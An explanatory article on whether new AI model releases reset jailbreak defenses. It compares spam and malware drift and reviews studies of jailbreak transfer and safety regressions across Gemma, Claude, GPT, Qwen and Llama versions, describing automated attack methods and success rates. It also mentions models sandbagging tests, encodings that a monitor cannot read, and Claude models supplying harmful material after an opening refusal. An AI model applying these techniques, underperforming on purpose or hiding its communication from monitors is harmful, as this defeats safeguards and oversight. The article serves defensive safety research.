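# Do new AI model releases reset defenses against jailbreaks?

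## What does it mean to say that a new model resets jailbreak defenses?

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out computer tasks on their own. Developers want them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. People have tried to get around those refusals for as long as these chatbots have existed.

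Developers also replace their models every few months. Some people argue that each new model brings new abilities, weak points and potential for harm, so most of what a company learned about protecting the old one no longer helps. They contrast this with spam and computer viruses, where filters improved year after year because earlier lessons still applied. The contrast is partly right, but it overstates how well the older defenses worked and combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

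### The layers of defense

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, inside the model or around it. The most common ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, try to stop a harmful exchange before the user gets anything out of it. (The institute, a British government body usually shortened to AISI, has studied more than 30 leading systems over two years.)

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it declines harmful requests by default. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment is one such method. A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the request or the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known example.

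An activation probe falls between the two. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at every internal stage, and a probe is a small detector that developers train to spot a pattern in them. The numbers have meaning only within one model, so the probe is specific to that model. AISI has tried probes on a related problem, detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. The probes worked well on small models at every level of task difficulty, but less well on a larger model that had to use outside tools. Both the model and the task had changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

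Other safeguards deal with people. A company can monitor for and ban accounts that repeatedly try to extract forbidden material, or run a bounty program for jailbreaks and fix the ones reported. Developers combine these measures because each has gaps. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* includes the usual illustration of this, a row of Swiss cheese slices in which one slice covers the holes in the next.

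Most of the defenses depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the classifier, and the developer cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded.

Researchers usually measure all this with an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts judged to have produced harmful content ÷ all attempts

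A jailbreak success rate means little without the criterion used to judge the answers. A study that counts every answer other than a refusal will report a higher rate than one that counts only correct and usable answers, even if both test the same attacks on the same model. AISI's criterion for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests to a given model, is fairly demanding. The answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so none of those systems had a complete defense for a new release to reset.

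### What spam filters and antivirus engines keep

A spam filter uses several kinds of accumulated knowledge, only some of which concern the wording of messages. Every user who marks a message as junk adds to a store of labeled mail. For text messages, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes apps that combine a text classifier with the sender's reputation, blacklists of numbers that users contribute, and lookups of the links in the message. Phone operators separately check routing data for forged sender names and suspicious volumes.

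Their own experiment shows how much of spam filtering doesn't depend on content. To test text classification alone, they had to register a new SIM card with no sending history, because reputation and volume checks could otherwise have interfered. A real spammer has to do the same every time a number is blacklisted, however cleverly he words the message.

Antivirus companies accumulate signatures, which are fingerprints of known malicious files, and they get the files largely from their customers' machines. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) adds that large security companies swap files and threat intelligence under sharing agreements, so one company's detection can help many others detect the same file. The paper's dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. On a rescan at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated products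 flagged each file. This is a selected sample, since a file that no product ever caught would have gone into the dataset as harmless. It shows that knowledge of a malicious file spreads once one company has it, but it can't show how often malicious files are never detected by any company.

The accumulated material keeps its value mostly because what it protects stays much the same. A mailbox receives the same sort of messages as it did five years ago, and an old malware signature is still useful on a computer that can run the file it detects.

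Old attacks also come back, and old labels are still useful against them. Industry partners told Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (*Beyond the TESSERACT*, 2025) that malware still circulates years after it first appeared. The early data-mining paper *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes spam as a mixture of constant, periodic and episodic material. *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019) likewise distinguishes between campaigns that end permanently, campaigns that never stop, and campaigns that return after a gap.

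### Those defenses decay too

Spam filters and malware detectors still become outdated, because the data they meet in use moves away from the data they learned from. In machine learning, this problem is called concept drift. According to the review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), models built on old mail lose accuracy until someone rebuilds them.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the decay for Android malware. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which is roughly the real-world share. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps only and tested them month by month on the following two years. The score was F1, which combines precision (how many of the flagged apps are really malicious) with recall (how many of the malicious apps the detector flags), and runs from 0 to 1. To get one number for the whole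 period they took the area under the monthly curve:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [F1(month k) + F1(month k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of test months, and a detector that was perfect and never aged would score 1.

Earlier papers had typically shuffled data from all years together before splitting it into training and test sets, so a detector could train on newer data than it was tested on. Tested that way, the well-known detector Drebin scored 0.91 and another, MaMaDroid, scored 0.83. When the data was kept in time order, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. The gap is partly decay and partly a correction of scores that had been too high, but a detector that went two years without updates still did much worse than its published scores.

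Upkeep turned out to be cheap, at least at first. The team simulated a company that hand-labels the apps its detector is least sure about each month and adds them to the training data:

| Apps labeled over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1% a month) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10% a month) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all of them) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For Drebin, the first 709 labels bought more than half of the improvement that all 71,988 did. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, which makes the cheap option about nine days' work and the full one about 900. Retraining also kept the 2014 apps in the training set, so defenders were topping up a stock of knowledge. They weren't starting again. (How much the old apps contributed by the end, the experiment doesn't separate out.)

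Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the same study in *TESSERACT*, following 259,230 apps through 2018. Drebin's yearly score fell from 0.72 to 0.51 to 0.39, then stayed at 0.39. A deep-learning detector had seemed to hold up better over time in the original study, but that advantage disappeared over four years.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained malware detectors on the first two years. The detector that did best at the start scored 97.5% on apps from those two years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 on. It rarely flagged harmless apps, even in the last period, but the share of malware it missed rose from under 2% in the first period to about half in the second and 64% in the last. Scores did recover somewhat between 2019 and 2022.

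These percentages vary by dataset. Haque and colleagues ran the same test on an older dataset and found a drop from 86% to 67%, then no further fall. Chow and colleagues compared five detectors on two respected datasets covering the same years and got consistently better scores on one of them because of how its makers had picked and dated the apps. Since the decay recurs across datasets but at different rates, I'd trust its direction much more than any particular rate.

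Text-message spam filters become less effective over time in the same way. *SpamDam* (2024) trained models on spam up to different cut-off years and found that performance on later messages fell less for models with more recent data. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), traditional models missed far more of the newer spam, while a language model given a little extra training on recent examples held up better.

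Deliberate evasion weakens a spam filter more than drift does. Salman and colleagues trained their own spam models on disguised messages to harden them, then tested them on disguises left out of the training. The protection carried over almost completely to disguises of the same class, but poorly to a structurally different class, such as swapping letters for look-alike characters. So even in spam filtering, learning from one attack protects mainly against similar attacks.

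Kan and colleagues repeated their test on Windows programs and PDF files and saw much less decay than on Android. TheScores were 0.80 over 21 months for Windows and 0.97 over ten weeks for PDFs, against 0.50 over four years for Android. They link the difference to how fast each platform changes: Windows has a slower development cycle and the PDF format barely changes, while Android and its app market change quickly. The comparison is rough because ten weeks is a short test and the Windows dataset counted a file as malware only if 40 or more antivirus products agreed, which probably favors easy cases. Still, it suggests that defenses become outdated at roughly the rate that the system they protect changes, which bears directly on language models.

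### What is different about a language model

A language model is the target of a jailbreak, part of the defense through its refusal training, and the source of any harmful instructions that result. When a developer replaces the model, all three change at once. In spam filtering, by contrast, the message, the mailbox and the filter are separate. A company can swap the filter without touching anyone's mailbox, and a new mailbox doesn't make the next scam more harmful.

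New models also replace old ones quickly by the standards of the older fields. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts on a new file take about a year to settle. A developer that needed a year to work out which requests and tricks were dangerous on a given model would often finish after the next model had come out.

But this is only a difference of degree. Classifiers and account records sit outside the model, and a ban, like a spammer's bad reputation, applies to a person whichever model they try to use next. How well each layer survives a change of model has to be measured, and may differ between layers. The carry-over share is the fraction of a defense's strength that survives the change, so a total reset would be a share of zero. For spam and malware defenses, the equivalent share over time is below one. Without retraining, Drebin's score in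 its fourth year was a little over half its first-year score.

### Four claims and a question of pace

"New models reset the defenses" can mean any of the following:

1. Jailbreaks that worked on the old model keep working on the new one.
2. An update weakens safeguards that used to hold.
3. New capabilities open up kinds of attack that didn't exist before.
4. A more capable model makes each successful jailbreak more harmful.

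Different meanings of "reset" call for different evidence. Researchers can test whether old jailbreaks keep working by running attacks developed on one model against its successor. A high success rate would mean that very little had been reset, because both the weakness and the attackers' knowledge would have carried over. A true reset would also hurt attackers by breaking their old techniques and forcing them to find new ones, which a defender might welcome.

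Weakened safeguards seem closest to what people mean by a reset. Researchers can test for this by running the same attacks on both versions of a model and looking for safety regressions, where the later version fails against an attack that the earlier one resisted.

A new model can also make new kinds of attack possible, and an old defense can miss these even if it works as well as before. AISI gives the example of a user and a model conversing in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret.

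The claim about danger isn't about the strength of safeguards at all. Roughly,

expected harm = attempts × attack success rate × harm per success

and a more capable model can raise the last term while the middle one falls. If a company halves the success rate and the harm from each success triples, its safeguards have improved and the public is half as badly off again, for the same number of attempts.

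How often new models are released affects all four. Suppose a team needs four months to bring a new model's safeguards up to the standard of the old one's. With one release a year, users get eight months of full protection, but with a release every three months they never get any, even if the team is just as good and learns just as much. A high carry-over share shortens the four months, so the share and the release interval have to be considered together. Frequent releases also give attackers less time to study each model, and it isn't obvious in advance whether attackers or defenders lose more.

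## Do jailbreaks found on one model work on its successor?

A prompt that jailbroke one model will probably fail if an attacker reuses its exact text on the successor. New prompts written with the same general technique are much more likely to work, although a new release sometimes blocks the technique too.

A jailbreak transfers if it was developed on one model and works on another. The most direct test of transfer between successive versions of a model used Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Outsiders can still run old generations of Gemma alongside new ones, which they can't do with a commercial model once its owner has withdrawn it.

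### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked one model from each of four Gemma generations, which Google released between 2024 and 2026. A search program generated the attacks. It disguised 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, then varied and recombined the results over 200 rounds of 50 attempts.

The search method, MAP-Elites, sorts prompts into a grid of 288 cells by strategy (such as role-play, a false claim of authority or a hypothetical setting), encoding and type of harm. It keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, so the finished archive holds a wide variety of attacks rather than a single best prompt. Mitra ran the search three times on each of four models, using a different random starting point, or seed, each time. Mitra then sent each of the 12 resulting archives, unchanged, to the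 other three models.

An attack counted as successful only if a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the answer as harmful and not a refusal. The first version of the paper counted every answer other than a refusal as a success, including harmless ones such as general advice on computer security. The second version, dated November 2026, corrects this and reports the old figure separately as the non-refusal rate.

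| Model | Parameters | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to attacks developed on this model | Non-refusals to the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Few of the attacks in the archives still worked on the other generations. Between 1.4% and 7.9% produced harmful content, depending on the pair of models, and no archive had a success rate above 2.8% on Gemma 4.

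Gemma 3 was the easiest of the four to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. Of the attacks developed on Gemma 3, 33.7% worked there and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4:

2.4 ÷ 33.7 ≈ 0.07

The archive's success rate on Gemma 4 was therefore about 7% of its rate on Gemma 3. If the judge's labels are right, at most about 7% of the prompts that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4. The share may be lower, because the 2.4% can include prompts that worked only on Gemma 4.

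The old attacks did worse on Gemma 4 than plain requests with no disguise. Gemma 4 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the 400 plain requests Mitra sent it. On Gemma 3, plain requests succeeded 11.3% of the time and attacks from other generations 4.5% to 6.7%, while on Gemma 1 the two were about level. This comparison is loose because the archives spread their attacks across the whole grid while the plain requests follow HarmBench's own mix, and because Mitra ran the plain requests only once per model. Still, there's little sign that a disguise developed for one generation helps against another.

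The old prompts probably failed because the search had fitted them too closely to one model to work on any other, rather than because Google had patched the holes they used. Archives from later generations also did badly on Gemma 1, at under 8%, and Google can't have patched Gemma 1 against attacks that didn't exist yet. Mitra therefore treats the 2.4% as weaker evidence of a general safety improvement than the first version had suggested.

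Transfer looks much higher under the looser criterion, which counts any non-refusal as a success. Gemma 4 failed to refuse 14% to 18% of the attacks from other generations, while Gemma 3 and Gemma 1 failed to refuse 44% to 52%. By that measure, the Gemma 3 archive would have kept 20% to 26% of its strength on Gemma 4. Counting non-refusals exaggerated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, but success on the original target by a factor of only 2 or 3.

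### How far to trust the 7%

The judge is a weak point. Mitra had a larger, 70-billion-parameter model check 52 of the highest-scoring answers. Of the 46 that the small judge had labeled harmful, the larger model also labeled 34 (74%) harmful. Their labels matched on 18 of 21 cybercrime answers but only 5 of 10 copyright answers.

Errors of this kind probably make transfer look worse than it is. The search selects prompts that score highly, so it also picks up some whose answers the judge wrongly counts as successes, and those prompts have no particular reason to score highly on another model. If only 74% of the successes on Gemma 3 were real and all of those on Gemma 4 were, the transfer rate would rise from 7% to nearly 10%. This correction is rough because the audit was small and covered only top-scoring answers, but it suggests that the judge's errors don't explain most of the drop.

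Mitra does not claim that the differences between models are statistically significant. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and a two-sided test counts both the observed split and its mirror image, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. The first version reported p-values of about 0.03 because of a bug in the test's code.

The generations differ in more than their safety training. Gemma 4 has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3, and only the two newer models accept images. Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2 in all three runs, and Mitra suspects that adding images disturbed the earlier safety training. But a change in the training recipe could also explain the result, as could a more capable model giving the search more ways to attack it.

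### A fresh search works better than old prompts

An attacker can rerun the search on the new model instead of reusing old prompts. When Mitra did this on Gemma 4, 12.3% of the resulting attacks worked, about five times the rate for attacks carried over from Gemma 3. The same program had reached 33.7% on Gemma 3, so it kept about 36% of its success rate (12.3 ÷ 33.7), compared with 7% for the reused prompts.

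Each search took around four hours, with one graphics processor running the model and a cheaper one running the judge. For this sort of attacker, the new release made nearly all the saved prompts useless, but replacing them took only an afternoon. The replacements restored only part of the original success rate, and the rest was harder to recover.

The drop in success also varied greatly by subject. On cybercrime, the search succeeded 83.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4, even though it could write new prompts with any of its six strategies. Whatever Google changed must have blocked far more than individual prompts. On misinformation, the rate fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%, and the Gemma 4 figure varied widely between runs.

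These experiments can't show how well human techniques survive. The program made about 10,000 attempts in each search and kept the prompts that scored best on one model. This selection favors wording that happens to work on that model. A skilled person usually has some idea of why an approach should work, and can rephrase it after a refusal or build up to the request over several messages. Mitra's replays sent the saved prompts unchanged, with no second attempt. The 7% is best read as the survival rate of automatically generated text, and a person adapting a good technique could do considerably better.

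The contents of the grid may also have reduced transfer. Five of its six encoding settings disguise the text with a cipher, altered spelling or unusual characters. Work on other models suggests that such disguises transfer poorly from one model to another.

### Why jailbreaks transfer at all

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated why some jailbreak prompts work on other models, even though prompts can fit one model so closely. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, or over 100,000 answers per model.

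A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). A jailbreak's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. It counted as a success on the target model if at least one of ten answers scored 0.5 or higher. This standard is more lenient than Mitra's, which allowed a single attempt, but it is realistic for an attacker who can keep trying.

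Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally. They couldn't compare the models' internal numbers directly, for the same reason that an activation probe works on only one model. Instead, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to every model and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Then they checked how far two models agreed about these neighbors:

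similarity = neighbor links found in both models ÷ neighbor links found in either

Two models that grouped the prompts identically would score 1, but pairs rarely scored above 0.5. The prompts were harmless so that the models' refusal behavior wouldn't affect the result.

The researchers then tested whether a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They used a standard measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

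Prediction was better for pairs of more similar models. No highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large.

AUROC depends on how the attacks are ranked, not on how many succeed. A target model could resist 98% of attacks and still produce a high AUROC if the few that succeeded were the strongest on the source model. So these results don't conflict with the low success rates between Gemma generations. They help predict which attacks will still work on a new model, and Mitra's replays measure how many do.

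The proposed explanation is that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how the model represents a disguised request, so another model that represents text similarly will tend to have the same flaw, even if a different company trained it to refuse. But a correlation can't establish this, because similar models often also share training data and safety methods, and either could be the real cause.

Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more alike on purpose, through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). They paired models from different families:

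| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |

Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also trained on 5,120 examples of its own refusals, so that it wouldn't lose the ability to refuse. None of the training data came from the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

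Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma and Qwen pair, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher than they had before the training. This held for all three pairs and at every cutoff the researchers used for a "strong" jailbreak. It also held for new attacks they optimized against the students.

This is good evidence that training one model to imitate another increases the transfer of jailbreaks between them. It is less certain that similar internal representations cause the increase, because a student model also picks up its teacher's habits of answering. Increases in transfer also didn't closely match increases in similarity during training. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at only one stage of the model's processing, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

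### What this predicts for new releases

If the explanation is right, the effect of a new release depends on how the developer made it. A point release, such as version 5.1 after version 5, may be the same underlying model with some more training. It should closely resemble its predecessor, so most strong jailbreaks should still work on it. A model trained from scratch on new data should inherit fewer of them. The version number alone doesn't show how a model was made.

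Results on fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose, support the first half of this. *One Leak Away* (2025) used activation probes on an original model to predict which jailbreaks would work on its fine-tuned descendants. For descendants of Llama 2, the probes were right at least about 75% of the time, even for a descendant not used to train them. Some of what determines whether a jailbreak works is evidently present in the original model and survives fine-tuning. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and fine-tuning by an outside user may change a model less than a developer's own update does.

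Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. The later version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) compares strategies and finds that persona-style jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character, transfer far more often than ciphers. Personas work through ordinary language, which all these models learned from broadly similar text, while ciphers depend more on the quirks of one model, including how well it can read the cipher. Role-play prompts should therefore be more likely than encoded ones to keep working on a new model. This difference probably accounts for part of the low transfer between Gemma generations, though Mitra's published totals don't separate the encoded attacks from the rest.

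### Optimized images and small models

Computer-optimized attacks on one model can fail to transfer to another, even when the two have a lot in common. The clearest case comes from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can calculate how to alter an image so that the model complies with many different harmful requests. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports such experiments on more than 40 open models.

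The images worked on the models they were optimized for and almost never on others. Optimizing one image against several models at once didn't generally help. It also didn't matter whether the original and new targets shared an image-processing component or a language model. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the similarity explanation, since two systems with the same language model share most of their machinery.

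There were two partial exceptions. Images transferred to some extent between models that started out identical and were then trained on slightly different data, and between stages of a single model's training. Attacking a larger group of models that closely resembled a chosen target also improved transfer to that target considerably. Both exceptions look more like a minor update than a new generation, so an old jailbreak of this kind might still partly work after a point release but would probably fail on a new generation. The models tested are now old and much weaker than current systems, so the result is better evidence about how optimized attacks behave than about how robust current systems are.

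Text attacks can transfer across much larger gaps between models. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University discusses how jailbreaks found on small open-weight models worked directly on frontier systems, the most capable models available. Fredrikson has seen an unusual number of attempts because he also heads Gray Swan AI, whose contests have drawn more than 15,000 people to attack AI systems for prize money. His examples show that jailbreaks can transfer despite a large difference in size, but not how often they do. Angell and colleagues describe transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially when the target has had heavy safety training.

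A low success rate can still be useful to an attacker, because failed attempts on an open model have few consequences for him and he may need only one success. If a Gemma 3 archive filled all 288 cells, a 2.4% success rate on Gemma 4 would leave him with about seven working prompts. Each is tied to a particular harmful request, though, so it's unlikely that any of the seven would produce what he wanted. A universal jailbreak would be far more useful, because one that still worked on the new model would get answers on most forbidden subjects.

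### Patching a prompt and patching a technique

A "jailbreak" can mean a specific text or the idea behind it, and developers can block the text much more easily. They can add it to the refusal training examples or train a safeguard classifier to recognize it and its close variants. The idea, such as hiding a request inside a story or spreading it over a long conversation, can be worded in endless ways, many of which honest users also write. To block it, developers have to train the model or the classifier to recognize harmful intent under disguises that weren't in its training data. Salman and colleagues' spam models also struggled with unfamiliar classes of disguise.

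In the early days of chatbots, even fixed jailbreak prompts could last a long time. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen et al., 2023), named after a family of prompts that told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. It found that the earliest of the five most effective had been in circulation for more than 240 days. People can keep sharing a prompt after it stops working, so 240 days is at best a rough guide to its useful life. Developers were also only beginning to patch such prompts then, so the figure is very weak evidence of how long a published prompt would last against a company that now watches for them.

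A weakness broader than any single prompt can persist from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 operate a computer through its graphical interface. The model assisted with some kinds of misuse, including keeping accounts for a criminal gang, that it rarely or never assisted with in text conversations. Anthropic got similar results from the previous model, Opus 4.5, in the same environment.

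Anthropic thinks its standard safety training is probably less effective when the model works through a graphical interface. Patching one spreadsheet request wouldn't fix that. The weakness could persist across versions as long as the training concentrated on conversation, and an attacker who knew about it wouldn't need a saved prompt.

Gemma 4's results on cybercrime show that such weaknesses aren't permanent. The search could use any strategy and write any prompts, and it still had almost no success. On misinformation, the same strategies still worked about half the time. So a technique can be nearly useless on a new model for one purpose and still quite effective for another, and an average over all subjects would hide this.

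Developers who test a new model with a library of old jailbreak prompts will probably overestimate its resistance to jailbreaks. Prompts optimized on its predecessor are likely to fail even if the new safeguards are no better, just as attacks from later generations failed on Gemma 1. A more informative test lets an attacker use the old techniques to develop new prompts on the new model. In Mitra's experiments, the success rate was 2.4% with the old prompts and 12.3% when the attacker started again on the new model.

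## Can an update make a model easier to jailbreak?

Yes, one kind of automated attack worked almost twice as often on OpenAI's April 2024 version of GPT-4 as on the version before it. More recently, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about three times as often as Fable 5 in an independent test, although part of that gap may come from a change in how the tester ran the attacks. Many updates strengthen safeguards, and a single update can weaken them on one subject while strengthening them on another.

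### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested the three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybercrime and child safety. Another language model, with its own refusals removed, reworded each request to try to get the Claude models to comply.

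Each of the three models was attacked in two ways. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once, for example by claiming some authority or posing a hypothetical, and never sees the target's answer. In a tree search, the attacker writes several versions, sees how the target responds, drops the least promising versions and refines the rest, for up to three rounds.

An automatic scorer selected the attacks that appeared to succeed, and five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. Franco read a sample of answers to persuasion attacks that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth of these answers opened with a refusal or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful material anyway.

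| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

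The models differ most in how often persuasion works on them. It worked on 33 of the 7,826 requests with Fable 5 and on 597 with Fable 5.1, about 18 times as many. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt did nearly as well as a full search.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 differ much less on tree search once attempts that got an empty response are left out. Fable 5 returned an empty response, which can't be harmful, to 44% of attempts. When it did answer, the search succeeded about as often as on Opus 4.8. Empty responses still protect the public, but they make the model less useful if honest users get them too.

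Fable 5.1 was weaker on some types of request but not others. The success rate of persuasion on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%, and the two methods together succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. But the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. On cybersecurity requests, attacks on both Fable models succeeded about 1% of the time or less, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8.

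Requiring four votes out of five matters only for the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes were enough. Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak however many votes Franco required, and Fable 5.1's disadvantage against it grew from 2.2 times with one vote to 5 times with all five.

### The attacker changed as well

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together and added Fable 5.1 some months later. The original attacker was a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. By the time of the later test it was no longer the strongest available, so Franco replaced it with a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. Fable 5.1 therefore faced a newer and possibly better attacker than Fable 5 did. The model that scored answers during the tree search changed too.

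Franco gives three reasons to think the new attacker doesn't explain everything. A better attacker should help both methods about equally, but persuasion improved far more. A better attacker also shouldn't make a target safer, yet child-safety attacks succeeded only about half as often. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

The child-safety result is good evidence that something in the model changed. The argument from the two methods is weaker, because a better prompt writer could easily improve one-shot persuasion more than tree search. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, while tree search gives a poor writer several more chances. Franco also describes the gap on answered tree-search attempts as exactly zero, although the published rates are 9.7% and 12.1%.

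Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco hasn't done it. The 18-fold rise seems too large to be explained by the change of attacker alone, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but how much easier is very uncertain. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is more certain because both models faced the same attacker.

### Older versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

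Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) followed three families of models through many more versions in *Robustness Over Time*. They first posted the work as a preprint in 2023 and kept adding models until a journal published it in 2026. The preprint has the full jailbreak figures.

They ran three automated attacks on each version. GPTFuzz randomly varies human-written jailbreak templates, PAIR has an attacker model rewrite its prompt after each refusal, and TAP is the tree search that Franco also used. GPT-4 judged the answers and was told to count any relevant information, or even a willingness to provide it, as a success. This criterion is much looser than Franco's, so the two sets of success rates aren't comparable.

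Liu and colleagues report how often each model rejected the attacks. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives these success rates:

| Version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
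| GPT-4, January 2024 | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o became harder to jailbreak with every update. GPT-3.5 improved in November 2023 but lost most of the gain in January. GPT-4 improved twice, but its April 2024 version did worse against all three attacks, with GPTFuzz's success rate rising from 46% to 86%. Results varied by only a few points between repeated runs, so chance can't explain a rise that large.

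Customers who requested GPT-3.5 by its general name, without specifying a date, never received the November 2023 version, which had resisted all three attacks best. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched them directly from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one.

The largest Qwen models, with 72 billion parameters, became much better at refusing plain requests but worse at resisting two of the attacks. From Qwen 1.5 to 2 to 2.5, the success rate of requests with no optimized attack fell from 78% to 31% to 8%. Over the same versions, the success rate of PAIR rose from 65% to 84% to 85%, and that of TAP rose from 64% to 72% to 79%. GPTFuzz's success rate fell from 91% to 76%. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the weaker resistance to PAIR and TAP.

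The Llama results are harder to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model appeared to reject all three attacks more often than the chat version, even though only the chat version had refusal training. Base models tend to continue a text rather than answer it, so the judge was probably counting useless output as rejection. It is fairer to compare Llama 2 Chat with its successor, Llama 3 Instruct, at about the same size. PAIR fell from 57% to 41% and TAP from 44% to 32%, while GPTFuzz rose from 24% to 32%.

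None of these models is current. The GPT versions date from 2023 and 2024, and Qwen3, the newest family in the study, dates from 2025. The results show that updates have weakened safeguards in the past, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens now.

### Google's own safety tests

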